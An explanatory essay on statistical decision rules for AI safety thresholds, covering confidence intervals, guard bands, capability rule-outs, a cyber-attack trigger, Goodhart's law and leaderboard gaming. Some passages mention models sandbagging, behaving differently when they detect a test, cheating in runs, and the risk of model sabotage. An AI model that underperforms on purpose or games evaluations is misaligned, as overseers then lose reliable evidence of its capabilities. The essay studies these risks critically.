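A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall. Its lowest score among the four parts would have been 39 per cent, in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes defining acceptable risk. Companies can improve a good deal by copying one another's oversight rules, but none of them yet has much worth copying on how much risk to accept.

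## Comparing an uncertain result with a threshold

A test may not settle whether a system meets the threshold a company has chosen. For example, the medicines assistant gave 30 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, a measured error rate of 3 per cent. That measured rate is within the limit if the company accepts up to 4 per cent, but the limit is meant to protect patients, and the test only samples their questions. Another sample of 1,000 might have produced 24 errors, or 38.

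A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. For 30 errors in 1,000, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.3 per cent. If the true error rate were 2.0 per cent, only one sample in 40 would contain 30 or more errors, and if it were 4.3 per cent, only one in 40 would contain 30 or fewer. Any rate in between fits the result reasonably well. Because some of those rates are above the 4 per cent threshold and others are below it, the test hasn't shown whether the assistant complies.

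### Three decision rules

Engineers and inspectors face this problem whenever they measure something near a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from a joint committee of eight international organisations, calls for a written decision rule on how measurement uncertainty affects the verdict. The guide distinguishes the limit on the true value, here 4 per cent, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between the two is the guard band.

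The company could use any of three rules. The table shows how many errors in 1,000 each one allows, and how often it would misjudge a good assistant (with a true error rate of 3 per cent) or a bad one (5 per cent).

| Rule | Accepts up to | Rejects the good assistant | Accepts the bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if the estimate complies | 40 errors | 3 per cent of the time | 8 per cent of the time |
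| Accept only if the whole interval complies | 27 errors | 67 per cent | under 0.1 per cent |
| Reject only if the whole interval fails | 53 errors | under 0.1 per cent | 70 per cent |

An assistant with 30 errors passes under the rules that allow 40 and 53, and fails under the one that allows 27.

Accepting an assistant on the estimate alone is called simple acceptance, or "shared risk", because the company and its patients both bear some risk of a mistake. If the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50 per cent. Requiring the whole interval to comply, known as guarded acceptance, protects patients but disadvantages the company. With the guard band of 1.3 percentage points here, two out of three good assistants would fail. Rejecting only if the whole interval fails, known as guarded rejection, protects the company and leaves patients with most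 of the risk.

Guarded rejection makes sense when a wrong accusation is the worse mistake. In one of OIML's examples, police measure speed with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 per cent. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if the reading is about 107 km/h or higher. Guarded acceptance is more common when someone wants to show that a product meets its specification. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty, which gives an accepted item at most a 2.3 per cent chance of breaking the limit.

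The guide treats choosing limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of mistakes. If the company knew nothing about the assistant's error rate before the test, the probability that the true rate is within the limit is now about 94 per cent. By the rule for weighing mistakes, the company should release the assistant only if a wrong release is less than about 16 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

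The company's prior knowledge also matters. OIML points out that wrong verdicts are rarer when a production process seldom makes items near the limit. If twenty earlier versions of the assistant all had true error rates close to 3 per cent, a result of 30 errors is more reassuring than it would be for a new design.

More testing also helps because it narrows the interval. With 60 errors in 2,000 questions, the measured rate would still be 3 per cent, but the upper end of the interval would be just below 3.9 per cent and the assistant would pass under all three rules. The company should fix the number of questions in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good makes a lucky pass more likely.

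Testing bodies disagree about whether they can leave measurement uncertainty out of the verdict. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022), the default policy of a large testing company, leaves it out and uses simple acceptance with no guard band. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the body that accredits British laboratories, explains why simple acceptance criteria alone are not a valid decision rule.

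The two positions differ less than they seem to, because laboratories that use simple acceptance often control their instruments, temperature and procedures so tightly that the remaining uncertainty hardly matters. OIML also describes a rule for checking measuring instruments that allows simple acceptance only if the uncertainty is at most a third of the permitted error. Tests of AI systems seldom meet these conditions. The upper end of the assistant's interval is above the limit, and many tests of dangerous capabilities use far fewer than 1,000 trials.

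### When a test finds no failures

Serious failures may be so rare that a test finds none, which does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a system fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets through 59 independent trials without a failure is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485,

or just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 59 trials can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. With 58 trials the figure is 0.051, which just misses. This claim has only an upper limit, so the whole 5 per cent chance of error is on one side. The interval for the 30 errors left 2.5 per cent at each end, and by that standard the tester would need 72 trials.

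The number of trials needed rises quickly as the claimed failure rate falls. It takes 299 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1 per cent. The number needed is roughly three divided by the rate. Showing that a catastrophe has less than a one-in-a-million chance per use would therefore take about three million trials. This is one reason developers instead test for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe.

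A tester who sees one failure can still show that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but needs 93 trials instead of 59. Requiring zero failures can reject good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, well within the limit, has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company asks 60 questions, but they are six questions in ten wordings each, and the assistant gets either all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. A perfect score then amounts to six independent successes, not 60, and rules out only failure rates above 39 per cent.

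The trials also have to represent the cases the claim is about. If one in 20 patient questions concerns children's doses, a random sample of 59 will contain about three such questions. Three correct answers rule out only error rates above 63 per cent for children's doses, even though the overall rate is probably below 5 per cent. A random sample also can't show how well a system resists deliberate misuse, because people who misuse it search for requests on which its safeguards fail, and testers have to search just as hard.

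### The cyber trigger

Anterola and colleagues apply a decision rule of this kind to dangerous capabilities. Their minimum threshold for cyber capabilities uses The Last Ones, a simulated company network from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the attack on this network has 32 steps across about 20 machines. The model starts without passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal login details and reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

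Under the proposed rule, a model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks is "distinguishable from zero". The evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance, calculates a 95 per cent interval for the completion rate and checks whether the lower end is above zero. For 2 completions in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56. Anterola and colleagues say using the lower end keeps the verdict from depending on a single noisy draw.

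Any success at all puts the lower end of the interval above zero. The lower end is about 0.0025 for 1 completion in 10 attempts and about 0.000025 for 1 in 1,000. This is because a model whose true completion rate is zero never completes the attack, so one completion proves that the rate is not zero. Requiring the lower end to be above zero is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one success, and the interval adds nothing to the rule.

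The verdict can depend heavily on chance. A model with a true completion rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 59 attempts. Whoever chooses the number of attempts therefore largely determines how strict the rule is. Anterola and colleagues require evaluators to fix the number in advance, but the choice still needs a justification.

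To guard against one lucky run, a rule would have to compare the lower end of the interval with a rate above zero. If that rate were 5 per cent, a model would need 3 completions in 10 runs, because the lower end is 2.5 per cent for 2 completions and 6.7 per cent for 3. Anterola and colleagues considered a 5 per cent cutoff but rejected it because someone would have to defend the number. But a rule can't discount a lucky run unless someone decides which completion rates are too low to matter.

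Whether the threshold is 1 completion or 3 could matter for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because sources differ on its score. Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI's report, and The Decoder, describing AISI's tests, both give 2 completions in 10. AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives 3 in 10. GPT-5.5 crosses the proposed threshold of 1 on either count, but it would cross the stricter threshold of 3 only on the later count.

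"At least one success" may still be a good rule, but it should be justified on the grounds that a model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck and that the consequence is stronger safeguards, not a ban. An evaluator should also read the record of a lone success, in case the model exploited an error in the simulation.

The same samples are also too small to show that the models that failed would rarely succeed. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex never completed the attack, and Anterola and colleagues give their success rates as below 5 per cent, based on 15 attempts for Opus 4.5 and 10 for each of the others. The calculation for tests without failures also works for tests without successes. At 95 per cent confidence, no completions in 15 attempts rule out only rates above 18 per cent, and none in 10 rule out only rates above 26 per cent. To show a rate below 5 per cent,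 each model would have had to fail all of at least 59 attempts.

Anterola and colleagues also take the first completions, in April 2026, as a sign that models had reached a new level of capability. The number of steps completed is better evidence for this than the earlier lack of completions, since the three earlier models averaged between 11 and 16 of the 32 steps and GPT-5.5 averaged 22.

Comparisons between the successful models are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues say that Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10 attempts, substantially exceeds GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10. If two equally capable models made 10 attempts each and completed 8 in total, the split would be at least this uneven about 17 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview had completed 3 of 10 in an earlier test, before AISI tested a newer version.

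The result also depends on how much computing the model may use. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens per attempt, because success keeps rising with the budget and nobody has yet found where it levels off. A fixed budget makes models comparable, but a model that fails every time with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. An evaluation meant to rule out danger should therefore allow at least as many tokens as a serious attacker would use.

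An interval around a completion rate does not account for the difference between the simulation and a real attack. AISI describes its networks as small and undefended, and the attacker already has access when the test starts. A 60 per cent completion rate there could correspond to a much lower rate against a company with a security team. Ten attempts on one network also do not show how much the rate varies between networks. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones but only 3 of 10 on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

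### What it takes to rule a capability out

Developers usually want to show that a model is below a threshold. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report released with it), Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a dangerous capability from tests that can rule it in. A rule-out test contains tasks that any model with the capability should be able to do, so a model that fails them probably lacks it. A model that passes may still lack the capability, just as someone can pass a basic arithmetic test without being qualified to work as a pharmacist.

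Some of Anthropic's tests have one threshold for ruling a capability out and another for ruling it in. On long tasks about obtaining viruses, a score below 50 per cent counts towards ruling out the lower of its biological capability levels, and a score above 80 per cent counts towards ruling it in. Scores in between call for further evaluation. Anthropic also reports the highest score from several versions of a model, which is a poor estimate of typical performance but a more cautious basis for ruling a capability out.

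For its higher biological threshold, Anthropic relied heavily on trials in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote laboratory protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus, with or without a model. The control group had only the internet. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had chosen two warning signs, a doubled score and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in protocols written with the model.

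| Model | Average score with the model | Ratio to control group | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |

The ratio of 1.97 implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. If that group had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been 2. One participant scoring lower than usual could make that much difference.

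To illustrate how wide the missing intervals might be, suppose that each group had ten people whose scores typically differed from the average by 0.15. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio would then run from about 1.5 to 2.7. Opus 4.5 stays below the warning level under simple acceptance, but under guarded acceptance, which suits a claim that something dangerous is absent, the trial would not have shown that the model is below that level.

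Later figures confirm that a difference of a few hundredths in the ratio means little. The Opus 4.6 system card reports an average score of 0.61 for the same Opus 4.5 group, instead of 0.668. If the control group's average were unchanged, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to 1.80.

The length of the trials also varied. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial, four in the Opus 4.5 trial and three in the Opus 4.6 trial. Anthropic compared each group with a control group that had the same amount of time, which partly corrects for this difference. But the ratio between the two groups' scores becomes harder to raise as the control group improves. If the maximum score is 1 and the control group averages more than 0.5, no model, however dangerous it is, can help participants double that average.

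For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the warning level for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, which it considered closer to the difficulties people would have in carrying out a complex protocol. The group with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, well above both levels. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives an average of 4.3 for Mythos Preview, which is between the two levels and would have triggered only the old warning.

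The average number of critical failures may be the wrong measure in any case. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, so the number of protocols with none is what matters. If failures occurred independently at each of the 18 points, an average of 4.5 would leave about one protocol in 180 without a failure, and an average of 1.8 would leave about one in seven. An attacker needs only one working protocol, and the share without failures would show more directly how likely an attacker is to get one.

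### Saturated tests and hidden ability

A rule-out test stops working once models pass it. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models. In the article, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year.

He was largely right about automated tests. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for AI research and for the higher biological threshold, scoring too high for them to rule those capabilities out. But its high scores did not prove that it had them. To tell whether a model is just below a dangerous level or well above it, evaluators need tasks around that level. Gekker and colleagues recommend choosing tasks at the threshold and within a margin of it.

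Low scores can also mislead, because a test may not bring out everything a model can do. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one. Opus 4.6 fell short of both levels with Anthropic's standard software for running the test, at 190-fold, but exceeded both with experimental software, at 427-fold. An evaluator who had used only the standard software would have wrongly concluded that the model could not reach either level.

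No computer program can prove that nobody will find a better way to use a model. Evaluators can make that claim more credible by giving the model good tools and plenty of computing power, removing its tendency to refuse, and reporting how much its score was still rising when they stopped. Anthropic does several of these things, including testing versions of its models without the usual safeguards.

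Because its automated tests were saturated, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, 11 said this was unlikely, 3 said it was likely and 2 said it was already possible. Some of the five who said it was likely or already possible had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 of 16.

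The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the 11 who had said no, and checking only the answers that point to danger can only make the model look safer. The rule for an earlier survey, about Opus 4.5, was also lenient. Under that rule, full automation of a junior researcher's job counted as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants thought the model capable of it and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Up to 8 of the 18 participants could have said yes without breaching the first condition, even though 8 informed people saying yes would be a strong reason to think that the model might have the capability. None of the participants actually said yes.

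### Precautionary classification

When tests can't establish whether a model has a capability, a developer may treat the model as if it does. In a statement quoted by Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 reached the High level for biological weapons but "treated" it as High as a precaution. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's lower biological threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards meant for models that had (*System card*, 2025). In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also treats that model as having the capabilities this threshold describes.

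This decision rule is guarded acceptance. The developer may skip the safeguards only if tests show that the model is below the threshold, so an uncertain result leads to safeguards. Because a model can be classified as High on an uncertain result, the number of models classified as High is the number that got the safeguards, which may differ from the number that have the capability.

This approach places unnecessary restrictions on some harmless models, and biologists with legitimate questions may get fewer answers. It is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one. It is also easier to accept once the safeguards exist, since applying them to one more model then takes little extra effort.

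Developers do not apply the rule in full at every threshold. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, where it was hard to rule the capability out cleanly. It still concluded that the model had not reached that threshold. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, one of the measures its policy required for models that had reached the threshold.

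The rule is also incomplete unless the developer says how confident it must be to rule out a capability. A company that requires 60 per cent confidence will clear many more models than one that requires 95. Sometimes the threshold is unclear too. Anterola and colleagues report that, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found even its lower biological threshold hard to apply with confidence because it was too loosely specified. A larger trial would narrow the interval around a score, but it wouldn't show what counts as "significant" help.

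## How people and systems respond once a threshold has consequences

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for the efforts of people who need a particular result. If the company can sell its medicines assistant only once the measured error rate is below 4 per cent, its staff will work to lower that rate. They can do this in ways that help patients or in ways that change only the test result.

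### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 work on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) uses the more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose pharmacists test ten assistants whose makers have never seen the 1,000 questions. The assistants with fewer errors will probably also give patients better advice, because answering the questions and advising patients require the same knowledge. If one maker then gets the questions and trains its assistant on the answers, that assistant's error count will fall whether or not its advice improves, so its low count no longer indicates good advice.

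The familiar wording is too strong, though, because some responses leave the measure as good as it was. Laufer and colleagues contrast a student who studies the material with one who perfects test-taking strategies. Both raise their scores, but only the first improves in what the test is supposed to measure. In their model, people use limited effort to reach some state that passes the test, so the relative effort each route takes matters a good deal. If learning pharmacology takes 100 hours and learning to spot the right answer from its length takes five, many students will learn the trick. A test on which the trick doesn't work will stay informative for longer.

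Raising a score without improving what the evaluator values isn't always wrong. In one of Laufer and colleagues' examples, law students take golf lessons because elite firms look for recruits who "fit in". The lessons don't improve their legal skills, but they may help a competent lawyer from a poor family get past an unfair criterion.

### What directions and thresholds reward

A directional criterion rewards every further gain in the score. A threshold rewards only the gain that takes a result across the line. Suppose a teacher has 18 hours for extra lessons, each hour raises one pupil's mark by one point, and the pass mark is 60:

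| Pupil | Mark now | Hours needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 45 | 15 |
| Carla | 57 | 3 |
| Dev | 75 | 0 |

If the authorities judge the school by its average mark, any way of dividing the hours adds the same 18 points, and the teacher has no reason to favour anyone. If they count passes, the best plan is to give Ben 15 hours and Carla three. Ana can't reach 60 in the time available and Dev has already passed, so neither gets any hours.

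The average looks fairer here only because an hour helps every pupil equally. If Dev learned twice as fast as Ana, a teacher who wanted to raise the average would spend all the hours on Dev. Under a directional criterion, a school can also always gain by inflating marks further, whereas a school that only needs passes has no reason to inflate a mark beyond 60.

### Pupils near the cutoff in Chicago

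The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law from 2002, judged schools by how many of their pupils reached a set level of proficiency. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the effects of this law and a similar 1996 district reform in Chicago's public schools. They compared pupils who took the tests after each reform with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

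Neal and Schanzenbach's results suggest that teachers shifted their attention towards whichever pupils were near the current standard, which differed between grades and years. This pattern is hard to explain only by pupils in the middle being easier to teach. Studies of other school systems have had mixed findings on who gains and who loses, so thresholds can have the effect seen in Chicago but may not always do so.

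All of this can happen without cheating. The pupils in the middle may really have learned more, which the law was meant to encourage. But the pupils furthest behind lost out, because teachers who took the count of proficient pupils seriously had little reason to help them. A rise from 59 to 60 adds to that count, while a rise from 20 to 50 does not. Judging schools by every pupil's progress would remove the sudden jump at the cutoff, but it would reward every extra point, including points gained by drilling pupils on the format of the test.

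### Results just past the significance cutoff

Researchers face a similar cutoff when they publish. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "statistically significant", and journals prefer such results.

In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) examined 50,000 tests published in three leading economics journals between 2005 and 2011. They found many p-values above 0.25, a shortage between 0.25 and 0.10, and a bump slightly below 0.05. They estimate that the missing results reappear as 10 to 20 per cent of the results that narrowly reach significance.

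Journals' preferences don't easily explain this pattern, because a journal that favours stronger evidence should accept a result with a p-value of 0.15 more readily than one with 0.50, which would not leave a gap around 0.15. Brodeur and colleagues think researchers chose the version of their analysis that came out significant. A researcher can, for example, include or leave out a control variable, or drop some unusual observations. If there is no real effect, five independent analyses have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁵). The true figure is usually lower because different analyses of the same data are rarely independent.

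The gap is where we would expect it if researchers were adjusting their analyses to reach significance. A researcher with a p-value of 0.15 may need only one plausible adjustment, while a researcher at 0.60 is usually too far away to try. Unlike the extra lessons in Chicago, these adjustments improve nothing of value. They leave the evidence for the effect as weak as before but make readers think it is stronger.

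Brodeur and colleagues inferred this from the shape of a whole distribution, so they can't say which papers near the cutoff are suspect. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a 1.97-fold uplift in Anthropic's trial, just below the warning level of 2, but that single result is not evidence of manipulation. An auditor would need dozens of comparable results to see whether too many fall just short of a threshold, and AI developers have published far fewer.

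### Private testing on a chatbot ranking

Chatbot Arena, run by the company LMArena, is an example of a directional criterion with large rewards. Visitors to its website type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 10 points wins about 51 per cent. A company cannot stop at any particular score, because a rival may overtake it. In November 2024 Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st.

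Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several versions can raise a published score through luck alone. Suppose a company submits identical copies of one model, and chance typically moves each copy's score by 11 points, which is about what the Arena's margins of error imply for a newly tested model. The best copy will on average score above the model's true level by the following amounts:

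| Identical copies | Expected gain from choosing the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

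LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. But that noise still gives a company that may discard the lower score an advantage over a rival that submits only one copy.

LMArena's stronger reply is that the benefit is small and temporary. It calculates that choosing the best of 50 copies after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in after release. The calculation is plausible, because four times as many votes halve the effect of luck, which would cut the 25 points in the table to about 12. Singh and colleagues' simulations show much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The size of the gain depends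 on how much the simulated versions differ, and LMArena says the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena therefore probably has the better argument about luck.

Real differences between versions are harder to settle, because new votes don't remove them. LMArena thinks a good test should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that companies find the version that best suits the Arena's voters, which may not be the best for other purposes. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks.

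LMArena objects that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and that a language model, not people, judges the answers. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6 per cent between ArenaHard and the Arena. But this is the kind of correlation Goodhart warned about, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on such questions. The experiment therefore shows a large gain on ArenaHard but only suggests one on the Arena.

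Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the ranking, and LMArena is defending its own product. The software developer Simon Willison, who has no model on the ranking, was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address hidden scores. He thinks hiding them also deprives the public of a useful signal about how well each company builds models.

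By September 2025, LMArena had changed its policy to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release, which addresses the effect of luck on the score. The policy also lets every company test several versions. But LMArena still shares the results of unreleased versions only with the company that made them, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish them all.

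### Safety thresholds reward low scores

Companies want high scores on a ranking, but a developer usually wants a low score when the threshold is for a dangerous capability. Low scores are much easier to fake than high ones, since an expert chemist can deliberately fail a hard exam that a student who doesn't know any chemistry couldn't pass by trying.

A developer whose model scores slightly above a threshold can make the model safer, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. It can also train the model to do badly on the test's particular questions, or test it less thoroughly. The choice of tools alone can change the score substantially. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on one coding test with experimental software than with the standard software. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could have stopped after the standard run. AI models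 may also behave differently when they detect a test, in which case a "below threshold" result covers only their behaviour when they detect one.

Risk thresholds leave even more room for convenient results than capability thresholds, since they depend on estimates instead of test scores. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can use the uncertainty and subjectivity of risk estimates to reach the result they want while making it look plausible. Small adjustments to several estimates are enough to bring a risk under the limit. Suppose a biological attack requires five steps, an honest estimate puts the yearly risk at 3 in 10,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the company lowers the estimated probability of each step by a fifth, the total falls to about a third of its former value (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), just under the limit. An outsider who reviewed any one of the five estimates would probably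 find it reasonable.

Koessler and colleagues think the incentive is weaker, though still present, when a company uses risk estimates only to set its capability thresholds. The estimate then affects many future decisions rather than a single release due next month. A developer may also prefer to raise the threshold rather than stay below it.

### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep test questions secret from developers so that they can't train models on them. But secrecy also prevents developers and everyone else from finding mistakes in the questions or the marking, and such mistakes are common enough that METR had to change or remove several of its tasks. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Singh and colleagues note that companies that run their own models for the Arena receive every question visitors ask those models. An assessor who runs a secret test on a model on the developer's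 servers also gives the developer the questions. The assessor may therefore need new questions for each test, and then has to show that they are as difficult as the old ones.

A developer also needs some tests for its own work. Weidinger and colleagues describe two uses of evaluation: guiding development, where engineers repeatedly adjust a system to improve its score, and assuring the public about safety. A score that engineers have spent months improving is poor evidence of safety, so it makes sense to keep separate questions for each use. This leaves less data for the final evaluation. If the developer sets aside half of its 1,000 questions for development and finds 15 errors in the other 500, the measured error rate is still 3 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval widens from about 2.0–4.3 per cent to about 1.7–4.9 per cent.

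Development and assurance tests also have to stay separate after an assistant fails. Under the simplest decision rule, an assistant with a true error rate of 5 per cent had an 8 per cent chance of passing the test with a limit of 4 per cent. If the company makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again with new questions, the assistant has a 34 per cent chance of passing within five attempts (1 − 0.92⁵). If the company studies the assistant's mistakes and then reuses the same questions, the assurance test has become a development test. Limiting the number of attempts, or requiring the company to publish all of them, would help, but it would sometimes hold back an assistant that had improved.

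Evaluators can also register a plan before they see any results. Evidence from economics suggests that the detail of the plan matters more than registration. The working paper *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registered studies often had no analysis plan, or one too vague to constrain the researchers. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results, but registered studies with a complete plan showed significantly less sign of researchers choosing their analysis to reach significance. Some of that difference may exist because careful researchers are more likely to write complete plans.

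A complete plan for testing an AI model would specify the model version, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computing budget and how to treat runs in which the model cheats. Writing all this takes time, and the plan can turn out to be wrong. If the testers discover halfway through that the scoring program rejects correct answers, they should fix it, even though the plan says otherwise. They can report the results with and without the fix, so that readers can see how much it mattered.

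Outside assessors have less reason than developers to want a particular verdict. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to use several assessors from different backgrounds, or that regulators check the developers' estimates themselves. Such checks would take a lot of expertise and work, because regulators would have to examine each estimate individually and might have to produce their own. Having each assessor estimate only one step of an attack would keep any of them from steering the total, but they may then overlook connections between the steps.

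Assessors may also have their own interests, like the university that inflates its grades. An assessor who depends on a developer for future contracts or continued access to its models has a reason to avoid an unwelcome verdict. Paying assessors from a common fund would weaken that incentive, though they would still need the developer's cooperation to see confidential information.

Using several indicators makes it harder to fake a result, because a trick that works on one test often fails on another. In Singh and colleagues' training experiment, the model improved greatly on ArenaHard but not much on other tests, so anyone who checked those would have doubted that it had improved in general. Using several tests helps less if they share a flaw, such as a format that the model has learned to recognise.

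The rule for combining indicators also affects how much a developer gains by holding one score down. If a model counts as dangerous only when it exceeds the limits on all five tests, the developer can avoid that label by keeping a single score low. If exceeding any one limit is enough, the developer has to keep all five scores low, which is much harder to do through manipulation. The second rule will also produce more false alarms, because each added test is another chance for a harmless model to exceed a limit by chance. A developer could accept this more easily if a single high score led to further testing, and stricter safeguards followed only if that testing failed to explain the score.

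## Who sets a safety threshold, and when it may be changed

A developer that can change its own safety threshold can pass a test without manipulating it, so how well the threshold protects people depends partly on who may set or change it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that safety thresholds should be set through a legitimate process, because measurement alone can't determine what is safe enough. Roughly, a process is legitimate if people who would have preferred a different threshold still have good reason to accept the result.

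### The case for each candidate

Developers know their own models best, and they can act quickly. Anthropic has revised its safety policy more often than most parliaments could revise a law. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

Developers also point out that the science is young. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, argues that limits on risk work in aviation because engineers have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little such data, and their systems may fail in new ways. The Forum therefore considers capability thresholds a reasonable compromise for now.

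A threshold set too early may also cover the wrong capability. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint that only prompts further tests. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the level of capability it had first chosen called for stricter safeguards. If a law had fixed that threshold, developers might still be building safeguards for it.

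At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, brought together AI developers, civil society groups, the EU's AI Office and people from nuclear power and aviation. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants doubted that AI could have numerical limits like those in nuclear power and aviation, because AI systems are new, keep changing and have countless uses. Others replied that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The youth of the science is a good reason to make thresholds provisional and easy to revise, but not to leave the revisions to developers. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that limits on risk should follow a discussion among many parties.

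Expert bodies, such as standards organisations and auditors, can compare several developers and have no model of their own to release. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided whether each developer's argument for safety was good enough. But experts who don't depend on the developers are hard to find. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) doubt that cross-industry initiatives count as independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all of the initiatives' funding.

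Regulators can bind every competitor at once, and they answer to elected governments. Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products' safety. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and how to respond.

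The people a system might harm have the most obvious claim to a say in its safety threshold. Even if they lack technical knowledge, they know things that experts don't. For example, a patient who lives hours from the nearest doctor can say whether she would accept an assistant that gets 3 per cent of questions about medicines wrong. Consulting those affected is harder when the danger is a pandemic, because everyone could be affected and someone has to represent them.

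### Whether developers are displacing older thresholds

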